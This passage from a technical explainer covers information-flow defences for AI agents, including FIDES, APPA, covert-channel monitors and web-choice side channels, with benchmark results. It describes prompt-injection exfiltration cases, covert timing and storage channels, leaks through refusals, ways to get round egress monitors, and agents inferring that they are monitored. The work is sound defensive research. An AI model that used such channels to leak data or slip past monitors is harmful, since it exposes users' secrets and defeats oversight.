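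The list of allowed sites let no data through, even though the model obeyed the attacker every time. Two filters that looked for suspicious content in addresses also let nothing through, but those results are hard to interpret because the agent tried to leak data in only 23% of runs with one filter and in none with the other. It is unclear why a filter that acts after the model has chosen a request would reduce the number of attempts.

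The 88% is a poor guide to current products, because Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker and tested one small model, far weaker than those companies now use. The comparison between defences is more useful, because a site list doesn't depend on how well the model resists attack. However, Lan and colleagues warn that an attacker may get around the list through a legitimate listed site that forwards requests, as happened in EchoLeak.

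### Open-world and closed-world reads

Tools in Model Context Protocol can be labeled open-world, meaning they deal with outside parties, or closed-world, meaning their domain is fixed and well defined. In the protocol's developer documentation, web search is the example of an open-world tool and access to the agent's memory is the example of a closed-world one. A tool without a label is treated as open-world, which is the cautious choice.

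"Outside" can mean outside the company's network or outside one computer, depending on where the tool runs. *Tool Annotations*, a manual page from the software supplier Outreach, labels all of Outreach's tools open-world because they contact Outreach's own servers. The page also describes read-only tools as safe to approve automatically. That may be reasonable for a customer who already keeps the records with Outreach, since the supplier learns little new from a query. Automatic approval would be a mistake for a web search, which is also labeled read-only and open-world.

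Model Context Protocol's advice on open-world tools is mostly about the data they return. It suggests that the software check this data for untrusted content, which helps against prompt injection but does nothing about data sent out in the request. It also mentions that a company could enforce a stricter rule and block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. With Outreach's labels, that rule would stop an agent from looking up a second customer after reading about the first.

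Microsoft's *Information-flow control* proposes a more selective rule:

- A closed-world read may always run.
- An open-world read may run only if all its arguments are public.

After opening the salary file, the office assistant could still search the manager's calendar. It could look up a public holiday on the web if the software could establish that the search terms were public, but it could not search the web for an employee's name and salary. Microsoft also suggests treating a displayed link to any site not on an approved list as a public channel. This rule would cover an image loaded directly from an attacker's site, but it would cover EchoLeak only if the list excluded the Microsoft service that forwarded the request.

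This rule is clearly better than treating all reads as harmless, and it deals with explicit flows directly. However, a request containing only public text can still reveal something private, because someone may infer why the agent made it. For example, the fact that a particular person's agent opened a clinic's page on a rare disease may be private, even though the page's address is public.

### Lampson's confinement problem

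Butler Lampson described the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Blocking its files and messages is not enough, because the program can alternate between heavy computation and idling, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. Lampson called such a path a covert channel because it was not meant for communication.

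Covert channels fall into two main groups. In a storage channel, the sender changes something that the receiver can later inspect, such as whether a file exists. In a timing channel, the sender changes when something happens or how long it takes. An agent that posts harmless comments on a public page could use both, since readers can see the number of comments and when each appeared.

Engineers measure a channel by its capacity, the most information it can carry. A choice among n equally likely options carries

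log₂ n bits

so a choice between two options carries 1 bit and a choice among four carries 2. A series of m such choices carries up to m × log₂ n bits. The capacity of one choice can be tiny while the total is large, as in CamoLeak, where a long enough series of image requests spelled out private text.

The US Department of Defense's 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, often called the Orange Book, set out how much leakage the department would tolerate. The department considered more than 100 bits per second a high rate, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and wanted systems to be able to record the use of any channel that could leak more than 1 bit every ten seconds.

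These thresholds suited bulk copying of documents. At 1 bit per second, a page of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each takes nearly four and a half hours to leak. A 128-bit encryption key takes about two minutes, and the answer to a yes-or-no question takes one second.

### What agents' web choices reveal

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a channel of this kind in web-browsing agents. They assumed that an attacker could only add a link to pages the agent visits and see requests to the attacker's own site. The agent follows the link and opens whichever page on the attacker's site seems most relevant to its task. Its choice gives the attacker a clue about the task, even though no request contains private text.

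One experiment compared six signals that an outsider might observe. In each test, the agent's current need matched one of four options, and the attacker tried to work out which. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

| What the attacker observes | Most it can carry | Tests with any signal | Correct when there was a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four pages the agent opens | 2 bits | 98.7% | 93.8% |
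| Whether a request arrives | 1 bit per round | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| How many requests arrive | 2 bits | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| The order of three requests | 2.6 bits | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| How much data the agent fetches | 2 bits | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| When a request arrives | 2 bits | 87.3% | 58.6% |

The attacker's errors reduce what a signal actually carries. If p is the share of correct guesses among k equally likely options, and the errors are spread evenly over the other options, the information per signal is

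log₂ k + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p) / (k − 1))

This gives about 1.6 bits out of a possible 2 for the choice of page, but only about 0.4 for timing, because ordinary network delays hide most of the signal. More options do not necessarily help the attacker. With sixteen clearly different pages, accuracy fell to 50%, which gives about 1 bit.

Each choice of page took 6.4 seconds, so the channel ran at roughly a quarter of a bit per second. By the Orange Book's standard, that would be acceptable in most settings. But an attacker who only has to pick out the right answer from a limited set of possibilities may need only a few choices. Six choices among four options can distinguish 4⁶, or 4,096, cases.

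Liang and colleagues then tried to reconstruct what users had asked. They used 500 questions from the StackExchange websites and 378 turns of conversation from 26 personas, with four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, and three models. They scored the result by comparing the concepts they recovered with those in the real question, giving half marks for a closely related concept. Precision is the share of recovered concepts that were right, and recall is the share of real concepts that they recovered. The F1 score combines the two:

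F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 was 0.89 for the StackExchange questions, after about 6.5 choices per question. It was 0.80 for the personas' profiles, which included facts such as where they lived and what they studied. When the researchers replaced the agent's real choices with random ones, F1 fell to about 0.1, so the information came from the choices rather than from a model guessing what people usually ask.

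These averages leave out runs in which the attacker saw no usable series of choices, which were 6% of runs for the StackExchange questions and 17% for the conversations. Results also varied by subject, from 0.93 for finance to 0.63 for technology, and some profiles revealed nothing. The biggest advantage the researchers gave themselves was choosing where to put the link. They first ran the agents to find which pages the agents visited early in their searches, then added the link to 2,600 of those pages. A real attacker would have to get a link onto pages that the target's agent happens to visit.

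The channel leaked the subject of the user's question and facts that came out over a conversation. The study did not test whether the same channel could extract a particular figure from a private file. For many people the question itself is sensitive, for instance when it concerns an illness, a debt or a visa.

### Why four defences barely helped

The researchers repeated the test with four defences. One marks untrusted text, another filters what goes into and out of tools, and a third checks whether each action serves the user's task. The fourth is FIDES, the label-based system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. None lowered F1 by more than 0.03, and FIDES lowered it from 0.89 to 0.87 for the StackExchange questions.

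The theory predicts this result for FIDES, which aims at explicit secrecy and allows implicit flows. The addresses came from the attacker's page and contained nothing from the user's question, so checking their content could not detect the leak. A stricter system could also treat the choice of address as confidential, because a confidential question influenced it. But it would then have to refuse every such request, and the agent could no longer browse the web to answer private questions.

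Liang and colleagues instead propose making the requests depend less on what the user wants. When the agent reaches an outside page, the software fetches everything the page links to and stores it locally. The agent then chooses among the stored copies, where no outsider can see its choice. If it needs anything else, the software mixes that request with unrelated ones in random order.

The first step comes close to noninterference, because the outside site receives the same requests no matter what the user asked. The later requests still depend partly on the user's needs, so they leak some information.

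| | F1 before | F1 after | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange questions | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Profiles | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

(The researchers averaged the scores of individual cases, so the F1 figures differ slightly from what the formula gives for the average precision and recall.)

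Recall stayed high because the attacker still saw requests for the pages that mattered. Precision fell because those requests were now mixed in with many others. The attacker could list ten subjects that might interest the user, but about seven would be wrong.

Under this defence, the agents fetched more than four times as many pages and the models took about 1.3 times as long. Liang and colleagues do not report whether the answers stayed as good. The extra requests could also be a problem for websites, which would have to serve pages that nobody wanted.

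### What a refusal reveals

Blocking an action can also leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that follows instructions in an attacker's text and tries to read a protected file. If the permission system refuses with "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the message reveals that the file exists, and the agent can include this fact in an email that the system allows.

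Chinaei calls this pattern causality laundering and defines it by four conditions:

1. The system denies an action.
2. A later action has an effect that others can observe.
3. No data returned by a tool links the two.
4. The later action would have been different without the denial.

Ordinary label tracking misses the leak because of the third condition. Labels travel with the data that tools return, and a refused read returns no data, so the email appears unrelated to the protected file.

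Each answer of "allowed" or "denied" carries at most 1 bit, but an agent can ask many times. By trying to open a hundred possible files, it could learn which ones exist and how the company protects them. Chinaei also cites tests in which agents worked out from blocked actions alone that something was monitoring them.

Chinaei's monitor records each refusal and links it to the agent's next tool call. It also blocks any call linked this way. In three hand-built scenarios, the monitor stopped this attack and two others, while a simpler tracker stopped none. Each check took less than a millisecond. However, three scenarios chosen to show the monitor's strengths are weak evidence, and the simpler tracker was not a full system such as FIDES.

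The rule also blocks harmless calls that follow a refusal, and Chinaei doesn't measure how often this would happen. Read literally, the published procedure would then block the next call too, because the block is itself a refusal. Chinaei acknowledges that an agent might still get past the rule by waiting a few steps before using what it learned from the refusal.

An easier precaution is to give the same refusal whether a file is protected or doesn't exist. This removes the clue in the example, but it makes mistakes harder to diagnose, because an agent that mistypes a file name would get the same message as one that lacks permission.

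Label-based control can also leak information through refusals. Suppose the office assistant normally answers outsiders within minutes, but may not reply once it has opened the salary file. An outsider who writes and gets no answer can guess that the assistant has been reading something confidential. This leak is usually minor, but it shows why a rule triggered by reading secrets cannot hide everything about them.

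### Timing and budgets for leakage

If some leakage is unavoidable, a designer can try to limit its rate. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's outgoing messages and gives each destination a budget in bits. The monitor is designed for cases where an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send. It rewrites messages to remove places where data could hide, estimates how many hidden bits each message might still carry, and subtracts that estimate from the budget. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

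If a budget starts at B bits and refills at r bits per day, the hidden data that can reach one destination in t days is at most

B + r × t

With a budget of 20 bits and a refill of 10 bits a day, a 128-bit key would take nearly eleven days to leak. The limit holds only if the monitor never underestimates how much information a message carries. Each destination has its own budget, so an attacker who can watch five destinations can receive five times as much data.

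Metere measured what gets past the monitor by hiding random bits in messages and having a receiver try to recover them. If X is the hidden bit and Y is the recovered bit, the measure is their mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum covers all combinations of x and y. The result is 1 bit if the receiver always recovers the hidden bit and 0 if x and y are unrelated.

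The monitor's default settings are cautious because aggressive rewriting can spoil legitimate messages such as tables and code. These settings reduced the capacity of the text channels by 60% on average. Several channels kept their full capacity, although the monitor flagged each attempt to use them. Enforcing every check reduced the measured capacity of the text channels to zero. One image channel could still carry up to 3 bits per image, because closing it would have ruined the pictures.

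Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Sending messages on a fixed schedule closed it completely, because the gaps between messages no longer depended on the agent. But a fixed schedule makes people wait for replies, so Metere leaves it off by default.

Metere designed both the monitor and the test, and a result of zero applies only to the hiding methods in that test. Metere points out that even a perfect monitor always lets 1 bit through, because the agent can choose whether to send a message.

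The monitor also cannot remove a secret that is part of a message's ordinary meaning. It blocks credentials and values that someone has tagged as sensitive, and it can rephrase sentences. But if an agent writes in plain English that the company will close its Leeds office, an accurate rephrasing would still reveal the closure. The monitor inspects outgoing messages, so it would not detect which web pages an agent opens.

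### How much covert channels matter

There is good reason to leave covert channels until last. GitLost published a whole private file in one comment, and EchoLeak put private data directly in a web address. When EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025) wrote that a dozen products had already had leaks of this type. An attacker who can get a document in one request has little reason to infer its subject from a series of page visits. A company whose agents can fetch any address on the internet should restrict that access before it addresses leaks through the order of their requests.

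The argument depends on explicit leaks staying easy. When Liang and colleagues tried an explicit attack on the same agents, using known templates for stealing data, it delivered the whole secret in only 0.38% of attempts. That is far below the 88% in Lan and colleagues' test, probably because the models were stronger and the setup did not favour the attacker in every way. The comparison with the web-choice attack is uneven, since the explicit attack had to deliver an exact secret while the web-choice attack got credit for approximate concepts. Still, the agents revealed what their users were asking about, even though they almost never handed over a secret when told to.

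Leaks through an agent's choice of page are likely to become more common as defences improve. Models are trained to refuse suspicious instructions, and filters look for private data in outgoing text. Neither is likely to stop an agent from opening the most relevant of four pages, because that looks like ordinary work and sends no private text. A more capable agent may choose the page more accurately.

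A low leak rate gives little protection when the secret is short. A diagnosis or the name of a takeover target may take only a few bits to reveal. A customer database is far too large to leak through a few choices, and even a password would take many.

For most organisations, restricting open-world reads is worth doing first, because it addresses both kinds of leak. If an agent cannot contact outside sites, their owners cannot observe its choices. When the work needs the web, a company can have one agent read private files without web access and another search the web without seeing those files. This does not prevent a leak when the question itself is secret, as it was in Liang and colleagues' study, because the searching agent has to know what to look for. The company then has to search a copy of the material it already holds, pay for extra requests that hide the real ones, or accept that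 outsiders may learn what it is interested in.

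## Labels enforced outside the model: how FIDES works

A company that gives private files to one agent and web access to another has to plan that split in advance. FIDES makes a similar separation inside a single agent while it works, by labeling data and checking the labels before each tool call. Microsoft researchers described and tested FIDES in 2025 in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

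FIDES changes the ordinary software around the model, which controls what text the model receives and which of its requests are carried out. It does not retrain the model or rely on it to detect attacks. An attacker who takes over the model still can't remove a label or skip a check. But the design depends on the people who label the data and write the policies.

### The labeled agent loop

Each label has an integrity part, which is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which lists the people who may read the data. The user's request and the agent's standing instructions normally start out trusted and public. The loop then runs like this:

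1. The software sends the model its context and keeps a record of the context's label.
2. The model requests a tool call. The software gives the request the same label as the context.
3. The software checks the request against the policy for that tool and refuses it if it fails.
4. If the request passes, the tool runs and the software labels the result.
5. The software adds the result to the context and updates the context's label.

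The last two steps use the join, ⊕:

label of result = label of request ⊕ labels of arguments ⊕ labels of the data the tool read

new context label = old context label ⊕ label of result

Once the office assistant opens an outside email, its context is untrusted from then on, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy.

A tool can label the parts of its result separately. Mail servers can often verify who sent an email, so an email tool might label the sender's address as trusted and the body as untrusted.

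The software also labels whatever a tool writes. If an agent saves a stranger's text in a note on Monday, the note is still labeled untrusted when the agent opens it on Thursday. This helps against poisoned memories if the agent's storage keeps the labels with the notes.

### Two policies and how they combine

The first policy covers consequential actions, such as paying a bill or deleting a file. The agent may take one only if the request and its arguments are trusted.

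The second policy covers confidentiality. If S is the set of people who may read some data and R is the set of people who would receive it, the agent may send the data only if

R ⊆ S

Sending a message is both an action and a disclosure, so either policy could apply to it. The result depends on which of them the company enforces:

| Agent's context | Recipients entitled to the data? | Action policy only | Confidentiality policy only | Either is enough | Both required |
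|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trusted | yes | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| trusted | no | allowed | refused | allowed | refused |
| untrusted | yes | refused | allowed | allowed | refused |
| untrusted | no | refused | refused | refused | refused |

With only the confidentiality policy, a prompt injection in an attacker's email could still make the agent send Ben a message, but the message could contain only what Ben may already read. The action policy alone stops the attacker from triggering the message, but an agent with a trusted context could still send a salary to the wrong person. This is the robust declassification described earlier, which treats such a release as the user's intention. Requiring both policies prevents both problems but blocks more legitimate work.

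GitLost belongs in the last row. With correct labels, every column would have refused the comment.

A tool that reads and sends data in one step can get past these checks. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that fetches a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. FIDES's loop checks the request before the tool reads the ledger, so the check can't take the ledger's label into account. Before checking a request, the paper's own system, also called APPA, adds the label it expects the tool's data to have. A company using FIDES could write a stricter policy for that tool or split the tool in two.

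### How variables keep the context trusted

With only the loop and the policies, an agent that opens one outside email can't pay a bill for the rest of the session. But the agent can often do its task without the model reading the email. Forwarding it, for example, only requires a way to refer to it.

FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, which are named containers in the software's memory, and shows the model only the names. The model can use a name as an argument in a later tool call, and the software inserts the contents just before the tool runs.

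FIDES hides a piece of data only if showing it would change the context's label:

context ⊕ data ≠ context

FIDES can therefore leave an email's trusted date visible to the model while storing the untrusted body in a variable. If the context is already untrusted, hiding more untrusted data would not protect its integrity, so FIDES leaves that data visible.

Variables also allow more precise policies, because a trusted request can now have an untrusted argument. A company could require a message's recipient to be trusted but let the text come from a web search.

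Some tasks, such as summarising the hidden text, need a model to read it. FIDES passes the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and stores its answer in a new variable with the appropriate label. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. An attacker's text may make the quarantined model give a false answer, but that model can't call a tool, and the main model doesn't see the answer.

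The main model can also open a variable with a tool called "inspect". This adds the contents and their label to the context, so the agent may then lose permission to take some actions.

### Summarising emails and creating a meeting

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the three latest emails and wants it sent to a colleague on Slack. When a basic agent with policy checks reads the emails, its context becomes untrusted. The action policy then blocks the Slack message, even if none of the emails contains an attack.

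FIDES puts the emails in a variable and uses the quarantined model to summarise them. It stores the summary in a second variable and passes that to the messaging tool. The main model's context contains the variables' names but not their contents, so it is still trusted. FIDES can send the message if the policy allows untrusted text in the message itself.

An attacker's email can still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return nothing. A stricter policy could require the text to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send a summary of anything a stranger wrote.

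The colleague may also have no right to read the emails. If satisfying either policy is enough, the message still goes out, because the user's request was trusted. If the company requires both, the software blocks the message.

The second example is harder because what the agent does next depends on what the emails say. The user asks the agent to look for a meeting request in the three latest emails and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can do this in five steps:

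1. The main model fetches the emails, which go into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. It opens the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the details in the format the calendar needs.
5. It passes those details to the calendar tool without opening them.

Step 3 brings untrusted data into the context, so a strict action policy would block step 5. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* proposes relaxing the policy here, because a yes-or-no answer is very unlikely to work as a prompt injection.

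### What a one-bit answer can still do

To make that exception, FIDES can add the type of an answer to its label. The types form an order based on how much information they can carry:

yes or no → choice from a fixed list → free text

The software can enforce the output type through constrained decoding, which restricts the model to the required format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no to determine whether a calendar entry is created, while rejecting untrusted free text.

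This is endorsement, decided in advance and limited to one bit. The same method can also declassify a secret. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information about a confidential file.

The limit stops an attacker from using the answer to tell the main model whom to pay or what to delete, but the attacker may still control which answer the main model gets. Kravchenko and colleagues make this point about a similar feature of APPA, where a hijacked model can pick a false value from the permitted ones.

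In the meeting example, a false yes does little harm, since anybody can send a genuine meeting request. It could do much more harm if the question is whether a manager has approved a supplier's invoice, because that one bit could release a very large payment.

The bits also add up, since ten yes-or-no answers can select among 1,024 outcomes. The one-bit limit doesn't apply to the meeting details, which go to the calendar without the main model reading them, so an attacker could choose the title, time and guests unless another rule restricts those arguments.

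### Explicit secrecy

FIDES is designed to enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of all the data that the tools can reach. The notation d₁ ≈ d₂ means that they contain the same public data, though their secrets may differ.

Run the agent on d₁ and record the tool calls it makes. Together, those calls act as a function g, which turns the data before the calls into the data after them. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every d₁ and the g that results from it,

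g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) for every d₂ ≈ d₁

In other words, repeating the same tool calls with different secrets must produce the same public data. An agent that calls a tool to copy the salary file to a public page fails this test, because different salaries would produce a different page.

The agent that sends a standard form to a recruitment firm after a bad review passes the test, because repeating the call produces the same form whatever the review contains. It fails noninterference because, under that definition, the agent runs again on d₂ and chooses its calls afresh, so it may not send the form.

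Read literally, the formula misses one important kind of copying, because it treats text the agent already holds as fixed. Suppose the model reads a salary and types it into a public comment. Repeating that call on different data would post the same figure, so the comment doesn't count as a leak under the formula. FIDES's labels are stricter. Once the model has read the salary, the software labels everything the model writes as secret, and the confidentiality policy can block the comment.

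The researchers do not claim that FIDES guarantees noninterference, which they consider too restrictive. Their definition of explicit secrecy assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and it excludes timing and network packet sizes. FIDES therefore does not guarantee protection against the implicit flows through web choices described earlier.

### Attacks on FIDES with GPT-4o

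*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports tests on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs. The researchers used one fixed attack, whose author knows which tools the agent has. All the agents in this comparison used GPT-4o:

| Agent | Successful injections without policy checks | Successful injections with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 0 |
| Variables only, with no way to read them | 0 | 0 |
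| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

The paper does not give the total number of attacks. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues ran 949 attacks on the same benchmark in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). If the FIDES test used a similar number, the 152 successful attacks would be about one in six.

Without checks to block its actions, FIDES's main model sometimes opened an untrusted variable and followed the instructions inside. This version had 21 failures, about the same as the 20 for a much simpler defence in which a model reads the user's request and removes any tools the task doesn't need.

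The basic agent with checks also stopped every attack, so the security in this test came from the checks. Variables mainly let the agent do more work under those checks.

The zeros exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successes against FIDES with checks. The researchers inspected the apparent successes for all the agents and excluded some because the software had blocked the harmful call but AgentDojo counted the attempt. They excluded others because the attack changed only the wording of an answer, or because the policy allowed the action. For example, the policy allowed an attacker to prompt a Slack message if the message contained no links and everyone in the channel could already read its contents. Zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though an attacker could still influence some of what the agent did.

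The policies in the test also ignored the labels on the arguments of consequential actions. If a user asks FIDES to pay a bill, the quarantined model can extract the account number and the main model can pass it to the payment tool without reading it. The request is trusted, so the payment goes ahead even if an attacker has changed the number on the bill. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) later restated the policy to let a company require particular arguments to be trusted. That would block the altered account number, but also a genuine one from the same bill.

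The researchers also had the advantage of knowing where the attacks would appear, and they labeled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This fairly tests whether the checks work when the labels are right, but a company doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their text.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that such systems have mostly faced fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker could look for mislabeled data or for harmful actions that the policy permits.

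Palumbo and colleagues independently tested FIDES's policy on AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, which has no variables. The attack success rate fell from 25.2% to 1.0%, not counting attacks in which the software blocked every harmful call. When the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, all by changing the agent's final answer, which the policy did not check.

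The security result therefore held up well, but task success fell from 79.0% to 32.2% without the repeated request, and was 33.2% with it.

### How much useful work remains

The original tests show how far variables can reduce that loss. The table gives the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed without an attack. The last column gives the percentage of tasks that one fixed series of tool calls can complete, whatever the data contains.

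| Environment | Basic agent, GPT-4o, no checks | Basic agent, GPT-4o, checks | FIDES, GPT-4o, checks | FIDES, o1, checks | Tasks with a fixed series of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

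Averaged over the four environments, the checks cut the basic agent's task success from 84% to 42%. Adding variables raised it to 50%. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 61% of tasks, compared with 44% for the basic agent with checks.

Travel is the exception. Many of its tasks need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context, so the checks did not reduce the basic agent's performance. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. Most of the difference disappeared with the stronger o1.

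FIDES with o1 came very close to the figure in the last column in banking and Slack. A better model would therefore add little under the same policies, because most of the remaining tasks require the agent to act on what untrusted text says. Office work and travel leave much more room for improvement.

With the checks turned off, FIDES with o1 completed only about 6 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic agent. Most of the drop in completed tasks with o1 therefore came from refused actions, and less of it from the added complexity of variables.

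### Tasks that fail by design

In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read an untrusted file and follow its instructions, such as to schedule a payment or update the user's details. The main model can't follow the instructions without opening the file, but opening it makes the context untrusted, so the software refuses the payment.

The checks can't distinguish a genuine instruction from an attack, because both are text from an untrusted source that leads to a payment. They therefore block both unless someone endorses the file or approves the payment.

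About 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks depend on data in this way, compared with 5% in the office workspace and 10% in travel. How much a company would lose therefore depends heavily on its mix of work. An agent that forwards and summarises documents would lose far less than one that carries out instructions in them.

Yes-or-no answers might make some of these tasks possible, but *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* did not test that. The tested version of FIDES omitted constrained decoding because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. It also used variables to hide only untrusted data, not secrets. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well FIDES handles label creep caused by confidential files.

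Sometimes the agent completed a task that should have failed. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted descriptions of the transactions but showed the trusted amounts and dates. The model partly guessed, deciding that a large amount looked suspicious, and changed the password. This broke no policy because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

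Other failures were ordinary mistakes. In one Slack task, the agent fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which made its context untrusted and blocked the rest of the work. An agent that doesn't know the policy can easily make this mistake.

### Newer models and fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind FIDES, argue that these comparisons make label-based control look worse than it is. The undefended agent in the tests can do anything without asking, whereas many real products ask a person to approve consequential actions. A fairer comparison would measure how much work an agent can finish without approval.

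They tested four designs on AgentDojo. The basic agent needed approval for every consequential action, while the others needed it only for actions that failed a policy check. The fourth design, Prudentia, adds planning to FIDES. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each completed with no approvals at all:

| Model | Basic agent | Basic agent with checks | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
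| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

FIDES beat both basic agents with every model, but moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 improved it by only about 7 percentage points. It also did not always reduce approvals. With GPT-5, FIDES needed about 41 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with about 40 for the basic agent with checks, although FIDES completed more tasks. Its model still opened variables without accounting for the permissions it would need later.

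Prudentia tells the model the labels and policies, and makes it explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so. With GPT-5, this cut approvals to about 7. The large gain suggests that much of FIDES's lost usefulness came from poor planning. GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES, so the model has to be good enough to use the extra information.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This should reduce approval fatigue, but much more depends on that one decision. If the user overlooks a malicious instruction added as an eleventh item, the endorsement allows it to direct the agent, whereas a separate approval prompt would at least have shown the user the harmful action.

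In the AgentDojo experiments, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would approve the right actions and stop the wrong ones, but they did not measure how well people make these decisions. The assumption is optimistic given how often Claude Code's testers approved a dangerous command.

On WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. The basic agent followed the attacker's instructions in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. But the user's tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so Prudentia never had to read the untrusted text. The results show how well variables work when the agent can ignore that text, but they give little evidence about tasks that require reading it.

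The additional steps also cost money. With GPT-4o, FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as the basic agent with checks, depending on the environment. That was still only 1.5 to 3.3 cents, compared with 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs. Most companies would probably accept them for work that involves payments or private records.

At least one related system, CaMeL, loses less than FIDES does. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

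### FIDES on models from 2026

Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because leading models now resist its attacks without any defence, which makes it less useful for testing security. They compared APPA with two versions of FIDES that they built with Microsoft's Agent Framework. One version only tracked labels and checked sinks, while the other also used variables and a quarantined model. They ran the comparison on GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

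On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks, they used ordinary instructions and then a "chaos" setting that encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in data. The chaos setting is a useful approximation of a hijacked model. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer office tasks, they used the same two settings. The ranges below cover all three models:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded: FIDES, labels and checks only | Attacks that succeeded: FIDES with variables | Attacks that succeeded: APPA |
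|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, ordinary instructions | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 3.3% | 0% |
| AgentThreatBench, chaos setting | 25.0% to 30.8% | 5.0% to 25.0% | 0% |
| Bench-Corp, both settings | 26% to 35% | 27% to 35% | 0% |

These failures came from gaps in what the policies covered. Checks in ordinary code should hold even when the model obeys an attacker, but they enforce only the rules they are given. On AgentThreatBench, the simpler version had no check between the agent's memory and its answers to the user, and 103 of 150 attacks through memory succeeded in the chaos setting. On Bench-Corp, the FIDES policies left out several rules that the tasks tested, such as exactly who could receive a document and which steps had to come first.

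Kravchenko and colleagues developed APPA and also wrote the policies for both versions of FIDES, so the comparison favours their own system. They acknowledge that the results apply only to these configurations. A company with better policies could get much better results from the same FIDES software, but it would have to find every route that needs a check, including the one from memory to the user.

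## Tracking which inputs influenced an output

Once the model has read a secret file, FIDES labels everything the model writes afterward as secret, even a thank-you note. Several research groups have therefore tried to identify which inputs affected an output, so that the software can ignore the labels on the other inputs.

### Why a model is harder to track than a program

In an ordinary program, taint tracking follows the code. If a line sets c to a + b, the tracker gives c the labels of a and b and doesn't change the labels of other variables. A language model has no such lines to show which inputs each word of its output depends on, so any input in its context may have affected any word.

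Comparing an output with the inputs doesn't reliably show which inputs influenced it. *Ghost in the Agent* explains that an agent may summarise or translate a document into text that shares no wording with it. The document may influence only the agent's choice of tool, which is called an implicit flow. The agent may also save a note and use it days later, in a session whose log contains no trace of the original source.

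Asking the model to cite its sources isn't enough to track which inputs influenced its output. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a claim from information that influenced it. For example, a false memory can cause an action without supporting any claim, so a model that cites its sources honestly might leave it out.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through language models as an open problem. According to the paper, software can for now only assume that the labels of all the inputs apply to the output.

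### One summary, labeled both ways

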